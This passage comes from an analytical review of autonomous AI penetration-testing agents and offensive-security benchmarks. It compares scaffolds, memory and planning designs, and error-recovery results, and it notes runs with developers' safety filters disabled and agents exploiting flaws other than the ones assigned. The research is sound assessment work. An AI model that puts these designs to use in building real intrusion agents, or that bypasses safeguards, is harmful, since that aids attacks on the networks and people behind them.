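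Some of the errors fit neither group neatly. The command-line agent used unreliable methods to control captured machines, and these broke down as the chain of machines grew. Its record also filled with raw output. In one run of 108 commands, a single command returned over 30,000 characters of file paths. Some agents gave up very early. One, running Sonnet 4 in a scaffold called CAI, found the web servers, tried three unrelated attacks and stopped.

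### What the Incalmo layer takes over

Incalmo does much more than type commands correctly, so the jump from 3 networks to 37 doesn't prove that execution was the limit. To find out which parts of Incalmo mattered, Singer and colleagues removed some of them and tested each variant on ten of the networks, except the last, which they tested on three.

| Version | What the model has to do | Result |
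|---|---|---|
| Full Incalmo | Choose among five broad actions | Success on 6 to 9 of 10 networks, depending on the model |
| No database or route list for the model | Choose among the same five actions and keep track of the network itself | Success on 1 to 5 fewer networks |
| No broad actions | Choose among 19 ready-made small actions | No success on any of 10 networks with any of 10 models |
| Language models execute every action | Plan, then have other copies of the model write the commands | No success on any of 3 networks |

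The most informative version gave the model 19 small actions that resembled the full system's building blocks. The model rarely had to write a difficult command, but it still failed everywhere. Correct commands alone were therefore not enough, and the broad actions must also have supplied something closer to planning, by determining which small steps to take and in what order.

Broad actions also leave the model fewer decisions to get wrong. If one broad action replaces four small ones, a chain of 32 decisions shrinks to 8. At 95% reliability per decision, the chance of finishing rises from 19% to 66%, with no improvement in the model. These numbers are illustrative, but they give reason to doubt that better execution produced the whole gain.

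The model also no longer has to diagnose failures. When it asks to move to another machine, the program looks up known flaws that could work there and tries the matching attacks. Incalmo therefore removes both typing errors and much of the recovery work from the model's job, so we can't tell from the 37 successes how much each change contributed.

Singer and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 3.5 as an executor in place of ordinary programs. When it executed all five actions, it never succeeded. When it replaced one program at a time, the result depended on which one, and the attack succeeded on all three networks when Sonnet 3.5 handled only movement between machines. Each executor had at most ten exchanges per action, which left limited room for recovery. The pattern fits the way failures compound in a long chain, which can tolerate one moderately unreliable part but not five.

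The planner still had to recover from dead ends itself. On the network modelled on the 2017 breach of the credit company Equifax, Sonnet 4 captured a web server that led nowhere, then turned to the other web server and found the logins it needed there. On the three networks where Incalmo failed, the attack required scans from both outside and inside the network, and the planner seemed not to account for the two giving different results. These were planning failures that produced no error message, and they became visible only once execution worked.

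Anthropic, which employs one of the paper's co-authors, published a comparison on the Equifax network in 2026. With a plain command line, Sonnet 3.5 searched its own machine, concluded that the environment was too restricted and quit without scanning the target network. With Incalmo, it stole data from all 48 databases. Anthropic argues that the model already had the strategic reasoning but lacked the technical knowledge and problem-solving. Alternatively, Incalmo's list of actions may have helped with the strategy, since seeing "scan a network" on a short menu hints at the first step the model missed at the command line.

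The newer Sonnet 4.5 completed the same attack from a plain command line in 2 of 5 trials. Schneier on Security's *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the model recognised the flaw and wrote the attack code without looking it up or iterating. This is an improvement in getting steps right the first time, but it is little evidence of how well the model recovers from errors. Sonnet 4.5 still made no meaningful progress without the toolkit on 5 of the 9 networks Anthropic tested.

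The toolkit's scores are also limited as predictions of real attacks. The first version of the study tested ten networks, and Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 summary that some of the tooling was built with those scenarios in mind. The later version's thirty generated networks reduce this problem but don't eliminate it, since the same researchers designed both the generator and the tools.

### A planner made of rules

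*Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the reverse experiment. Its system, CheckMate, uses a classical planner, a program that works out a valid sequence of actions from a description of what each action requires and changes. A language model carries out the actions and translates the results into a form the planner can use. The paper reports a success rate more than 20% higher than Claude Code's on a set of deliberately vulnerable systems, at less than half the time and cost.

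CheckMate's planner isn't told the solution, so it avoids the leak in Cybench's questions. But CheckMate also fills in some execution details of its actions beforehand, which spares the model many small corrections. Its gain therefore comes from both better planning and easier execution. The same is true of Incalmo, though its main change is to execution.

### CyScenarioBench's attack trees

In *CyScenarioBench*, Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, tries to make the agent's errors easier to identify without giving the agent any help. It describes each scenario as an attack tree, a diagram of the routes to the attacker's goal that records what each step requires. An evaluator can then check whether the agent chose a branch that could work, and whether its picture of the network is still accurate after its own actions have changed something.

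Irregular derives the scenarios from real incidents and builds new environments for them, with monitoring tools and simulated employees who respond to the agent. The tests cover a single task, a path along one branch, or a whole campaign with several possible routes. The benchmark records wrong branches, dead ends, poor troubleshooting and steps that the system's state made impossible. Of the designs described here, it comes closest to scoring recovery directly.

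The design depends on complete trees, because an evaluator could record a good decision as a wrong branch if an agent finds a workable route that the tree leaves out. Irregular also acknowledges that its measure of how errors accumulate over long runs is coarse. The scenarios are private, which keeps solutions out of training data but prevents outsiders from checking the trees.

The published results are success rates. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* reported that no model the company had tested had solved any of its scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved 7 of 11 scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 28%. It also solved all 22 of Irregular's single-task challenges at least once, but Irregular notes that its performance declined when a task needed sustained coherence or quick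 decisions. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, reports a success rate of 59% for the newer model, which solved 9 of 10 scenarios at least once, and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Better single-task performance could account for much of the doubling without any improvement in recovery. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85%, while evading detection stayed at about 50%. These changes are much smaller than the doubling, but small gains compound over a chain of steps. In a chain of ten independent steps, raising the reliability of each from 88% to 95% lifts the overall success rate from about 28% to about 60%. Counts of wrong branches and failed troubleshooting would help to show whether recovery also improved, but the assessments of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra don't include them.

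### A two-by-two experiment

A cleaner test would vary both kinds of help on the same targets. Each agent would attack each network several times under each of four conditions (no help, a supplied plan, execution taken over, or both), with the same total number of turns.

| | Agent writes its own commands | Software carries out the commands |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent makes its own plan** | $S_{\text{none}}$ | $S_{\text{exec}}$ |
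| **Agent receives the plan** | $S_{\text{plan}}$ | $S_{\text{both}}$ |

Each $S$ is a success rate. $S_{\text{both}}$ should be close to 100%. If it isn't, the plan, the software or the network is faulty and the other three numbers are hard to trust.

Suppose a run succeeds only if the plan is sound and the agent executes it properly, and that these are independent. Supplying the plan then leaves only execution to go wrong, and handling execution leaves only planning. This gives a prediction to check:

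$$S_{\text{none}} = S_{\text{plan}} \times S_{\text{exec}}$$

Suppose agents succeed 60% of the time when given a plan and 50% of the time when execution is handled for them. If planning and execution failures are independent, agents should succeed 30% of the time with neither kind of help. A result of 10% would suggest that the two weaknesses make each other worse, for example because a crashed attack leads the agent to abandon a sound plan. A result well above 30% could mean that the targets that are easy to plan for are also easy to execute against, or that agents that fail on one route often find another.

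The example also shows that how much of the failure comes from planning depends on whether the agent or software runs the commands. Supplying the plan adds 30 points when the agent runs its own commands (30% to 60%) and 50 points when software runs them (50% to 100%). A study that varies only the plan measures just one of these effects.

Even the full experiment wouldn't isolate recovery, because the software column combines several kinds of help. That column needs two versions of the software. The first turns the agent's stated intention into a correct command and returns the raw output, including any failure. The second also diagnoses failures and tries alternatives, as Incalmo's programs partly do. The difference in success between the two would measure how much the agent loses by having to recover from failed commands itself. The plan should give the order of goals but leave out facts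 that the agent would normally have to discover, such as which server is vulnerable. Otherwise, the experiment will also measure reconnaissance.

Nobody seems to have published results for all four conditions on the same targets. Cybench covers the left column, and the main Incalmo comparison covers the top row. *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks*, from April 2026, varied several factors together, running ten models on 200 capture-the-flag challenges. The solve rate was 9.5 points higher in an environment with over 100 security tools installed than in a standard one, and the tools and the choice of model mattered most. But the study's guidance consisted of automatically written prompts and tips for each category of challenge, which are much less than a plan for a particular target. The agent also still had to run the additional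 tools and deal with their errors itself.

Singer and colleagues already have most of what they need to fill in the missing row. They wrote reference solutions for the networks in their failure analysis, and they could turn these into plans for the command-line agent. Such a plan should eliminate most of the agent's irrelevant tasks, which made up at least 47% of the total. How many attacks would then succeed depends on how many of the relevant tasks the agent can carry out or repair, a number their paper leaves ambiguous.

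## Agent designs meant to improve recovery

Most developers of attack agents have changed the scaffold so that the agent repairs more of its own errors, instead of giving it outside help like Cybench's questions or Incalmo's programs. Published designs share four ideas: identifying the type of error before retrying, storing discovered facts outside the text the model rereads each turn, estimating whether a line of attack is worth continuing, and abandoning approaches that keep failing. Much of the evidence for these ideas comes from the people who built the systems, and few experiments test one idea at a time.

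### Diagnosing an error before retrying

The earliest agents could not handle failure. He and colleagues describe text-only systems that proposed the next step whether or not the last one had worked. Later agents ran their own commands and had retry logic, but they often repeated the same command with a reworded prompt and never found out why it had failed. *From Capabilities to Performance*, by Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025), reports that agents similarly kept issuing malformed commands even when they had feedback that would have corrected them.

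VulnBot is one of the five systems that Deng and colleagues tested. According to He and colleagues, it classifies each failure as a tool error or a strategy error before it retries, and uses a different recovery procedure for each. This helps only if the classification is right. An agent that mistakes a strategy error for a tool error will keep revising commands for an attack that can't work, and one that makes the opposite mistake will abandon a sound plan because of a mistyped command.

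Red-MIRROR, a system from 2026, varies the form of a failed action within a turn. Across turns, it takes a majority vote on whether a step worked before moving on. Voting should catch occasional misreadings, but it won't catch a mistake the model makes every time it sees the same output.

In their survey, He and colleagues conclude that diagnosing failures matters as much as planning in long attacks, because results improved at each level of sophistication. They cite a study by Happe and colleagues in which agents tried to gain higher privileges on Linux machines. Reflection on past failures raised the success rate from 33% to 66%, and full guidance raised it to 83%, so reflection gave about two thirds of the benefit of full guidance. But the survey lists this result in one line of a table, without the number of runs, and the task involves a single machine. The wider comparison also mixes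 systems that ran on different targets with different models.

In tests by Deng and colleagues, VulnBot matched or beat the other four systems on the 13 practice machines with every model, but it never led the next best by more than one machine. On GOAD, the simulated company network, it captured one machine at most. VulnBot also splits the work among several agents, so its small lead on the practice machines may not come from its handling of errors.

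### Keeping discovered facts outside the model's context

A model's context is the text it receives at each turn. Deng and colleagues gave three 2024 models 50 short penetration-testing instructions, padded with realistic tool output to fill the context to different levels. The models followed 94% of the instructions at moderate loads, 78% when the context was 60% full and 61% when it was 80% full. At higher loads, 42% of the failures involved ignoring information in the context and 31% involved inventing tool output.

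PentestGPT v2, the redesigned agent from the same study, therefore keeps a separate database of the machines, services, login details and weaknesses it has found. At each turn, the scaffold gives the model the steps that led to its current position, the stored facts about the current target and short summaries of the other paths. The agent can use a password many turns after finding it. A separate record can also help an agent avoid misjudging whether it has succeeded, because the agent can check its own account against the record.

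External storage preserves false facts just as well as true ones. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their agent can't tell a real weakness from a convincing fake planted by a defender. Once the agent has recorded the fake as a finding, it may keep returning to it.

### Estimating difficulty and dropping failing paths

PentestGPT v2 keeps a running estimate of each path's difficulty, based on the model's guess at how many steps remain, the strength of the evidence so far, how full the context is, and the success rate on that path. The agent gathers more information if the path looks hard, attacks if it looks easy, and lets the model decide when it falls in between.

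In 50 runs on a separate copy of GOAD, GPT-4o's guesses at the number of remaining steps were off by 4.2 on average, a large error when an attack takes five to ten steps. GPT-4o ranked paths by length much more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.71 (1 would be a perfect ordering), so the planner uses only the ranking.

The agent drops a path that still looks hard after repeated attempts, but it can reopen the path if it later finds login details that might help there, so dropping a path too early does less harm. Agents without a rule for dropping paths can loop indefinitely. Huang and colleagues traced 68% of the looping failures they studied to instructions that gave no condition for stopping, and another 22% to parts of the agent that didn't share memory.

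To tune the planner, Deng and colleagues varied how strongly it avoided difficult paths, using GPT-4o and 30 runs from other practice machines.

| Avoidance of difficult paths | Backtracking rate | Subtasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 68.4% |
| Mild | 21% | 71.2% |
| Moderate | 34% | 73.8% |
| Strong | 42% | 72.1% |
| Strongest | 51% | 69.8% |

More backtracking helped up to a point, and then the agent began to leave difficult branches that it could have completed. The same trade-off appeared in tests of how readily the agent dropped a branch for good. The least patient version wrongly dropped 8.4% of branches and wasted an average of 2.1 attempts on hopeless ones. The most patient version wrongly dropped 1.2% but wasted an average of 6.9 attempts. Completion stayed between 71% and 74%, so patience made little overall difference, although a modest effect could easily go undetected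 in 30 runs.

### What each component of PentestGPT v2 added

Deng and colleagues then added the components one at a time to a basic agent with a plain command line. Every version used GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning.

| Version | Web challenges solved | Practice machines taken (of 13) | GOAD machines captured (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With the tool layer | 68% | 9 | 2 |
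| With search control added | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With memory added | 85% | 12 | 4 |

Search control here means the difficulty estimates and the tree of possible attacks they guide. Better tools helped on the web challenges but made no difference on the company network, as the researchers' division of failures into missing tools and poor navigation would predict. The size of the web gains fits that division less well, because search control and memory together added 17 points, compared with 14 for the tools, even though these challenges typically take only one to three steps. The tool layer also handles some recovery itself. It rejects malformed commands before they run and can switch to an alternative when a tool fails.

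On GOAD, the total gain was two machines. The final version captured the same four machines in all three trials, so its score is probably not luck, but there are no repeated trials for the intermediate versions. The agent found a working route to the fifth machine but then reached its token limit, the amount of text it could process. On the 13 practice machines, scores varied by about one machine between trials, which is as large as the gain from tools or from memory.

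Memory was added last, so the experiment doesn't show what it would do without search control. Some of the gain from memory may also come from fixing a weakness in the basic agent, which kept only a sliding window of recent text and so lost older findings. The basic agent was not a strong baseline overall. Codex had solved more of the same web challenges (67%) with the older GPT-5, although on a partly repaired set.

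Deng and colleagues also conclude that difficulty estimates help beyond what the attack tree contributes, but their component test can't show this because it adds the tree and the estimates in one step. Better evidence comes from the tuning runs, where considering difficulty when choosing the next path raised subtask completion from 68.4% to 73.8%. However, the researchers picked the best of five versions on those same runs, which probably overstates the gain.

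### Earlier and more frequent pivots

Across the 13 practice machines, the redesigned agent, PentestGPT v2, went an average of 5.1 steps down a path before pivoting, compared with 12.4 for the original PentestGPT. The number of branches explored per machine rose from 3.2 to 7.8, and successful pivots rose from 0.4 to 2.6. The new agent also permanently abandoned 4.2 branches per machine.

The new agent may pivot more successfully as well as more often. If an agent that explores $b$ branches pivots $b - 1$ times, the original agent succeeded on about 0.4 of 2.2 pivots (18%) and the new one on about 2.6 of 6.8 (38%). These rates are rough because an agent can return to an earlier branch, and Deng and colleagues don't define a successful pivot.

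The comparison can't show that the difficulty estimates caused this change, because the two systems differ in their tools and memory as well as their planners. The original PentestGPT also needs a person to run its commands. Better tools alone would make more new branches succeed, so an agent with the old planner and the new tools might have scored well above 0.4.

### Five additions to three older agents

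Huang and colleagues tested recovery more directly with adaptive planning, which lets an agent reorder its subgoals or change its route after a partial failure. They tested it alongside four other additions on three agents, using practice machines and tasks that ranged from scanning to attacks on Active Directory. The table gives the share of subtasks each agent completed at the start and the change in percentage points they report for each addition.

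| Addition | AutoAttacker | PentestGPT | PenHeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 25.9% | 41.2% | 52.1% |
| Shared memory | +12.3 | +13.7 | +4.2 |
| Messages between the agent's parts | +15.6 | +16.2 | +11.8 |
| Checks before using a tool | +14.1 | +12.9 | +6.6 |
| Adaptive planning | +27.1 | +11.0 | +20.3 |
| Real-time monitoring | +5.0 | +5.0 | +5.0 |

Of the additions, adaptive planning had the largest effect on AutoAttacker and PenHeal. Three others had larger effects on PentestGPT, perhaps because it already kept a tree of its tasks. Real-time monitoring helped with intercepting traffic between two machines, a task every agent had failed because it couldn't react to brief events on the network.

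For each agent, the starting rate and the five gains add up to exactly 100%. Separately measured gains would rarely do so, because two additions will often rescue the same subtask. Huang and colleagues may have assigned each failed subtask to the addition that should fix it. If so, the 27.1 points are the share of AutoAttacker's subtasks whose failure they blamed on poor replanning, and no experiment measured the gain. The main text of the paper doesn't explain the pattern, so the figures are a safer guide to where these agents struggled than to what adaptive planning would achieve.

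GPT-4 on its own completed 72.7% of the subtasks, slightly more than any of the three agents did with any single addition. However, it received 23 human interventions across the task categories, compared with 5 for the original PenHeal, so some of its recovery may have come from the person operating it.

### Whether scaffolds matter less as models improve

Deng and colleagues argue that older scaffolds mostly worked around weaknesses that better models no longer have, such as small contexts and poor knowledge of security tools. On the web challenges, the five older systems scored between 27% and 39% with GPT-4o and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5. The gap between best and worst fell by a quarter, from 12 percentage points to 9. Their description of gaps shrinking "by over half" refers to relative differences. On the 13 practice machines, they report that the gap shrank from two machines to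 one, excluding Cochise, which compromised four machines with either model. With Cochise included, the gap grew from two machines to four.

Later results from the same study support the argument better. With GPT-5.2, the basic command-line agent solved 54% of the web challenges, while four older scaffolds solved between 50% and 61%. The basic agent also did about as well as the scaffolds on the practice machines and GOAD. The years of design work in those scaffolds added little once the model was good enough. Similarly, Lovelace and colleagues found that notes on earlier work didn't help a newer agent that had already stopped repeating itself.

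The main evidence that gains from agent design will last as models improve comes from PentestGPT v2. It beat the best older scaffold on the web challenges by 24 to 31 points with each of three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro), with and without extended reasoning. Extended reasoning helped every system but didn't consistently narrow the gap. Deng and colleagues take this as evidence that better models won't replace difficulty-aware planning.

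That conclusion goes beyond their data. They tested the older scaffolds on models of different generations, but they compared the new one with its rivals on only three models, all of roughly the same generation. A fairer test would run the new scaffold and a strong general coding agent on several generations of models.

Independent results for PentestGPT v2 are also mixed. In a live competition in 2025, it compromised 10 of 13 newly released machines that had no public solutions, but no other agent ran under the same conditions. When Li and colleagues tested it on ten machines released in 2026, it took full control in only 1 of 20 runs, and Claude Code did so in none. The specialised scaffold therefore had almost no measurable advantage in that test, though an advantage is hard to detect on such difficult targets.

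Models can also learn to do some of what scaffolds now do for them. He and colleagues describe Pentest-R1, a model trained first on expert walkthroughs and then through practice on interactive challenges. During practice, it learned to correct errors, which the walkthroughs had not shown. Removing the practice stage substantially lowered its performance. If training like this keeps improving, search control may become another temporary workaround. However, Sonnet 4.5 made no progress on more than half of Anthropic's networks without Incalmo, which suggests that scaffolds can still make a large difference on long attacks.

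### How a weak scaffold understates a model

A success rate measures a model and its scaffold together, so an agent that fails with one scaffold might succeed with a better one. With GPT-5.2 and extended reasoning, the web score ranged from 50% to 85% and the GOAD score from one machine to four when only the scaffold changed. An assessor who used the weakest scaffold would have reported that the model was much less dangerous.

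The understatement should be greater for long attacks. In the illustrative calculation, raising the repair rate helped far more on the 32-step chain than on the five-step one. Two scaffolds can therefore perform almost equally on short challenges but very differently in a full intrusion.

A weak scaffold can also hide differences between models. With extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 scored within two points of each other on the web challenges in all four older scaffolds, but Opus led by six points in PentestGPT v2. Scores vary by two or three points between trials, so this evidence is only suggestive.

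A model's measured danger at release can also become out of date without any change to the model, because anyone can improve a scaffold later. Deng and colleagues published the code for theirs. Assessors who rely on a model's failures need to leave a margin for better scaffolds or repeat the assessment when those appear.

Using the scaffold with the best published score doesn't solve the problem, because developers often tune a system to their own targets. He and colleagues note that PentestAgent succeeded on 74% of its developers' benchmark but 21% of a shared one. Even a strong scaffold can understate a model's ability on some targets. For example, PentestGPT v2's rules made it abandon the undocumented protocol, so it is unclear whether the model would have solved the problem with more time. Running several scaffolds, including a capable general coding agent, on targets their developers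 haven't seen gives a better lower bound on what the model can do.

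## Exploiting known and unknown vulnerabilities

An agent does much better when it knows which flaw to attack, whatever scaffold it has. A known vulnerability is a flaw that someone has already disclosed, also called a one-day once a fix exists. An unknown vulnerability, or zero-day, is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The gap between an agent's results on the two kinds is a poor measure of how well it adapts, because an agent can miss an unknown flaw without meeting any errors, just by looking in the wrong place.

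### GPT-4 with and without a description

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, reproduced 15 known flaws in a sandbox, most of them in web applications. They built a simple agent with a browser, a terminal and web search. Using GPT-4, the agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) when given their public descriptions, but only one (7%) without them. GPT-3.5 and eight open models exploited none even with the descriptions. These models are long out of date, but people still cite the two percentages as evidence about what agents can and can't do.

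GPT-4's 87% success rate is the share of flaws it exploited in at least one of five tries. Single tries worked 40% of the time, so even on the 13 flaws it could exploit, GPT-4 failed in more than half its tries. Each new try starts with a clean record and gives the agent another chance to choose a good route. The 87% therefore reflects restarts as well as recovery within a run.

Fang and colleagues conclude that finding a flaw is harder than exploiting it, and most of the drop to 7% supports this. Without the description, GPT-4 named the correct flaw in 5 of the 15 cases and exploited one of those, so 10 of its 14 failures came before it had identified the correct flaw. The other four look like failures to build an attack, but GPT-4 may have named the right flaw in only one of its five tries. At a 40% success rate, one try at each of the five flaws it named would produce two exploits on average,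 which is close to the one it achieved.

Without the vulnerability description, the agent planned badly at the start and then failed to change its approach. It listed several kinds of attack, chose one and tried variations on it, but did not try another kind when these didn't work. It also took slightly fewer actions than with the description (an average of 21.3, compared with 24.3), although it had much more to do.

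Known flaws also required some adaptation. One successful run took 100 steps, 70 of which the agent spent navigating a WordPress site. One of the two flaws that GPT-4 never exploited was in an application whose forms appear only after the user clicks on something else. The agent knew what the flaw was, but it kept trying to use forms that weren't there yet and could not diagnose this ordinary navigation problem.

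### Teams of agents on undisclosed flaws

The same research group then tried to fix the failure to pivot by changing the scaffold. In Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues' *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024), a planning agent explores a website and decides what to attack. A manager then sends one of six agents, most of which specialize in one kind of attack. The manager can read the results and send the same agent back with more detailed instructions, or choose another.

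This team of agents exploited 42% of 14 web flaws within five tries and succeeded in 18% of single tries. The flaws were disclosed after GPT-4's training data ended, and the team wasn't given their descriptions. The published ratios imply that a lone GPT-4 agent without the descriptions succeeded in about 4% of single tries and exploited about 21% of the flaws within five. A lone agent with the descriptions did better than the team, by a factor of up to 1.8 over five tries.

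Much of the improvement came from choosing the right specialist. When Zhu and colleagues removed the planning structure and picked specialists at random, the success rate for single tries fell to a thirteenth of its original level. So the scaffold supplied the change of approach that Fang and colleagues' agent never made. It is less clear that any of the agents learned from failure. In one run, the manager sent the same specialist to a site three times with generic instructions. The specialist first stopped early and returned a list of ideas, then exploited a different flaw from the one in the test, and finally exploited the intended one. Three independent attempts could have produced the same sequence.

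The test was also easier than a real search for unknown flaws. The software's makers already knew about all 14 flaws, though the agent did not. Zhu and colleagues gave the agent extra information where an attack needed it, such as a user account. They also chose only flaws that they could exploit by hand, whereas a real attacker doesn't know whether there is a flaw to find.

### CVE-Bench and CyberGym

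Two larger benchmarks followed in 2025. *CVE-Bench* (2025) covers 40 critical flaws in web applications, each with a reference exploit. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists published results on the benchmark, and the best success rates from March 2025 were 10% without the flaw's description and 12.5% with it. The description added only one success in 40, compared with 12 in 15 in Fang and colleagues' test. The agents tested on *CVE-Bench* evidently needed more than knowledge of where the flaw was.

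By February 2026, OpenAI reported 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex, apparently on 34 of the 40 tasks. Both results come from the original version of the benchmark, and *CyberEvolver* notes that a later audit found problems with how that version judges success. The old and new agents faced the same faults, but a stronger agent may benefit from them more often. Even so, after a rise from 12.5% to 90% in eleven months, Fang and colleagues' percentages no longer indicate how well current agents perform.

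*CyberGym* (2025) tests agents on 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects. The agent gets the code and a text description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. The best agents succeeded about 20% of the time in 2025. Their runs also turned up 34 previously unknown flaws and 18 older patches that were incomplete. Triggering a flaw is only the start of an attack, because crashing a program doesn't by itself give an intruder control of it.

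### Building working exploits in 2026

Two benchmarks from May 2026 test whether agents can turn a flaw into an attack that runs the intruder's own code. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the agent gets the code, a description, an input that triggers the flaw, and two hours to exploit it. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that wasn't publicly available, exploited 157 of the flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 120, and no other model exploited more than 54. The targets' standard defences and the developers' safety filters were switched off in these runs. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards any exploit.

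Mythos Preview's successful runs took an average of 55 minutes and 226 calls to the model. Not every call corrects an error, but an agent that could write the attack correctly the first time would rarely need that many. With a six-hour limit, Mythos Preview kept adding successes well after the second hour, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 made almost all of its progress in the first 30 minutes.

Other models gave up too early. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped after concluding that a flaw couldn't be exploited. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes per flaw and exploited 7, while Opus 4.6 spent 67 minutes and exploited 15. PentestGPT v2 made a similar choice with the undocumented protocol. However, some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit, in which case stopping is correct. At least one run exploited each of 239 flaws, so counting how many of those Opus 4.7 dismissed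 would partly show how often it was wrong to stop.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured where agents get stuck. It tested them on 41 known flaws in V8, with V8's defences on, and gave them the patch that fixed each flaw. Each model had three runs of up to 300 turns per flaw. The table gives the number of flaws on which at least one run reached each stage.

| Stage | Mythos Preview | Best of eight public models |
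|---|---|---|
| Ran the flawed code | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 |
| Gained limited control inside V8 | 35 | 16 |
| Gained control beyond V8's sandbox | 21 | 2 |
| Ran its own code | 18 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 reached the last stage on one flaw when it ran in Codex. Lee and Brumley say that Mythos Preview faced no barrier within the sequence, but they base this on the 21 of 35 flaws where it had already got past the sandbox. It got stuck at the sandbox on the other 14. The public models' runs ended with very different numbers of turns left, which Lee and Brumley take as evidence that more turns wouldn't have helped.

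In a second set of runs, the software reminded the model to continue if it stopped early, and to submit whatever it had after 50 turns without a submission. With these reminders, GPT-5.5 gained limited control on 22 flaws instead of 13, but still never ran its own code. Some of that gain may be work it would otherwise have left unsubmitted. Mythos Preview reached the last stage on 16 flaws with reminders, down from 18 without them. Reminders apparently help an agent finish work it can already do, but do little to get it through steps beyond its ability.

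Both benchmarks are older than GPT-6 Astra, so their scores are minimums for what current models can do.

### Recalling, adapting and finding

An agent can succeed on these tests by recalling a published exploit or the method behind one, by adapting an attack to a target that differs from the one in the publication, or by finding a flaw that nobody has pointed out. Most scores reflect a mix of at least two of these abilities.

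| Test | What the agent receives | Best result | What could produce a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Description, web search | 87% in five tries | Recall, adaptation |
| Zhu and colleagues | No description, some help such as a login | 42% in five tries | Finding, adaptation |
| *CyberGym* | Description, code | About 20% in 2025 | Locating a described flaw, recall |
| *ExploitGym* | Description, code, triggering input | 17% in one try, defences off | Adaptation, recall of methods |
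| *ExploitBench* | Description, code, patch | 44% in three tries, defences on | Adaptation, recall of methods |

The percentages can't be compared across rows, because the targets, the help and the number of tries all differ.

Adaptation is the ability closest to error recovery, and *ExploitGym* comes nearest to isolating it. Wang and colleagues retested each model on the flaws it had exploited, this time with the standard defences on, so the easiest way to exploit each flaw no longer worked. Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 of its 157 flaws and GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120.

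Some of that loss is due to chance, because some successful runs fail when repeated. In *ExploitBench*, Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two of three runs on the flaws it could exploit. If that also held for *ExploitGym*, a second pass under the same conditions would have kept only about 105 of the 157. The defences would then account for the fall from about 105 to 45, which is still large. Wang and colleagues didn't rerun the flaws the models had failed to exploit the first time, but few of those would have become easier with defences on.

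*ExploitGym* also recorded agents switching to a different flaw from the one they were given. Its agents prove success by retrieving a hidden string, and a second agent then checks whether they used the supplied flaw. Mythos Preview retrieved 226 strings, 69 of them through a different flaw, and GPT-5.5 retrieved 210, 90 of them through a different flaw. Most often, an agent noticed a more useful flaw near the supplied one and switched to it. More rarely, it concluded that the supplied flaw couldn't be exploited and looked for a new one elsewhere in the program.

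That rarer behaviour is one of the clearest examples of a pivot in these tests, because the agent recognised that it had hit a dead end and found another way to the same goal. The main score counts these runs as failures, which makes sense for comparing models on a particular flaw, but the figures of 226 and 210 are more useful for judging whether an intruder would get in.

These runs also don't prove that the agents found new flaws unaided. Many targets were old versions of popular software, and Wang and colleagues point out that the agents may already have known about other flaws in them. An agent could therefore recover from a dead end by giving up on the supplied flaw and recalling another.

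### Why neither score measures recovery

Exploiting a known flaw can require a lot of recovery. A published description may leave out most of what an attacker needs, and a published exploit may assume a version, setting or memory layout that the target doesn't have. The agent then has to work out why the attack crashed, often from very little feedback. Wang and colleagues note that a crash in the Linux kernel leaves almost no information, and that many kernel flaws depend on timing that the attacker can't fully control. With those flaws, a blind retry is sometimes the right response. In 2026, agents in real campaigns also had to deal with unexpected configurations when using known exploits.

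An agent may exploit a known flaw without making any errors, as Sonnet 4.5 apparently did on the simulated Equifax network.

An unknown flaw can be simple, and an agent that reads a lot of code and checks for common mistakes may find one on its first attempt. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a set of 344 bug-hunting tasks in browser engines and the Linux kernel, reports that its runs found three vulnerabilities and earned a $20,000 bounty from Google. This is good evidence that agents can find flaws that matter to a vendor. It doesn't show whether the successful runs overcame any dead ends or just happened to look in the right place, because an agent that never recovers from an error can still find a flaw given enough runs. The same limit applies to the 34 unknown flaws from *CyberGym*.

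A simple test of recovery would take a known flaw and a working exploit, change one thing about the target so that the exploit fails, and compare agents that are told about the change with agents that aren't. Both groups would have the same flaw and starting exploit, so the difference in their success rates would come from having to notice and diagnose the change. None of these benchmarks includes that comparison.

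### Answers seen in training

Recall also distorts the results when the solution, or much of it, was in the model's training data, a problem called contamination. An agent that recalls the answer appears to have worked it out. It will also make fewer errors than it would on a new target, so its record understates how often it would need to recover there.

The simplest way to rule out recall from training is to test agents on flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Eleven of the 15 flaws Fang and colleagues tested met this condition, and GPT-4 exploited nine of them (82%). But the agent could search the web during the run, and may have found information there beyond the flaws' descriptions. Zhu and colleagues checked by hand that their agents didn't look up the flaws.

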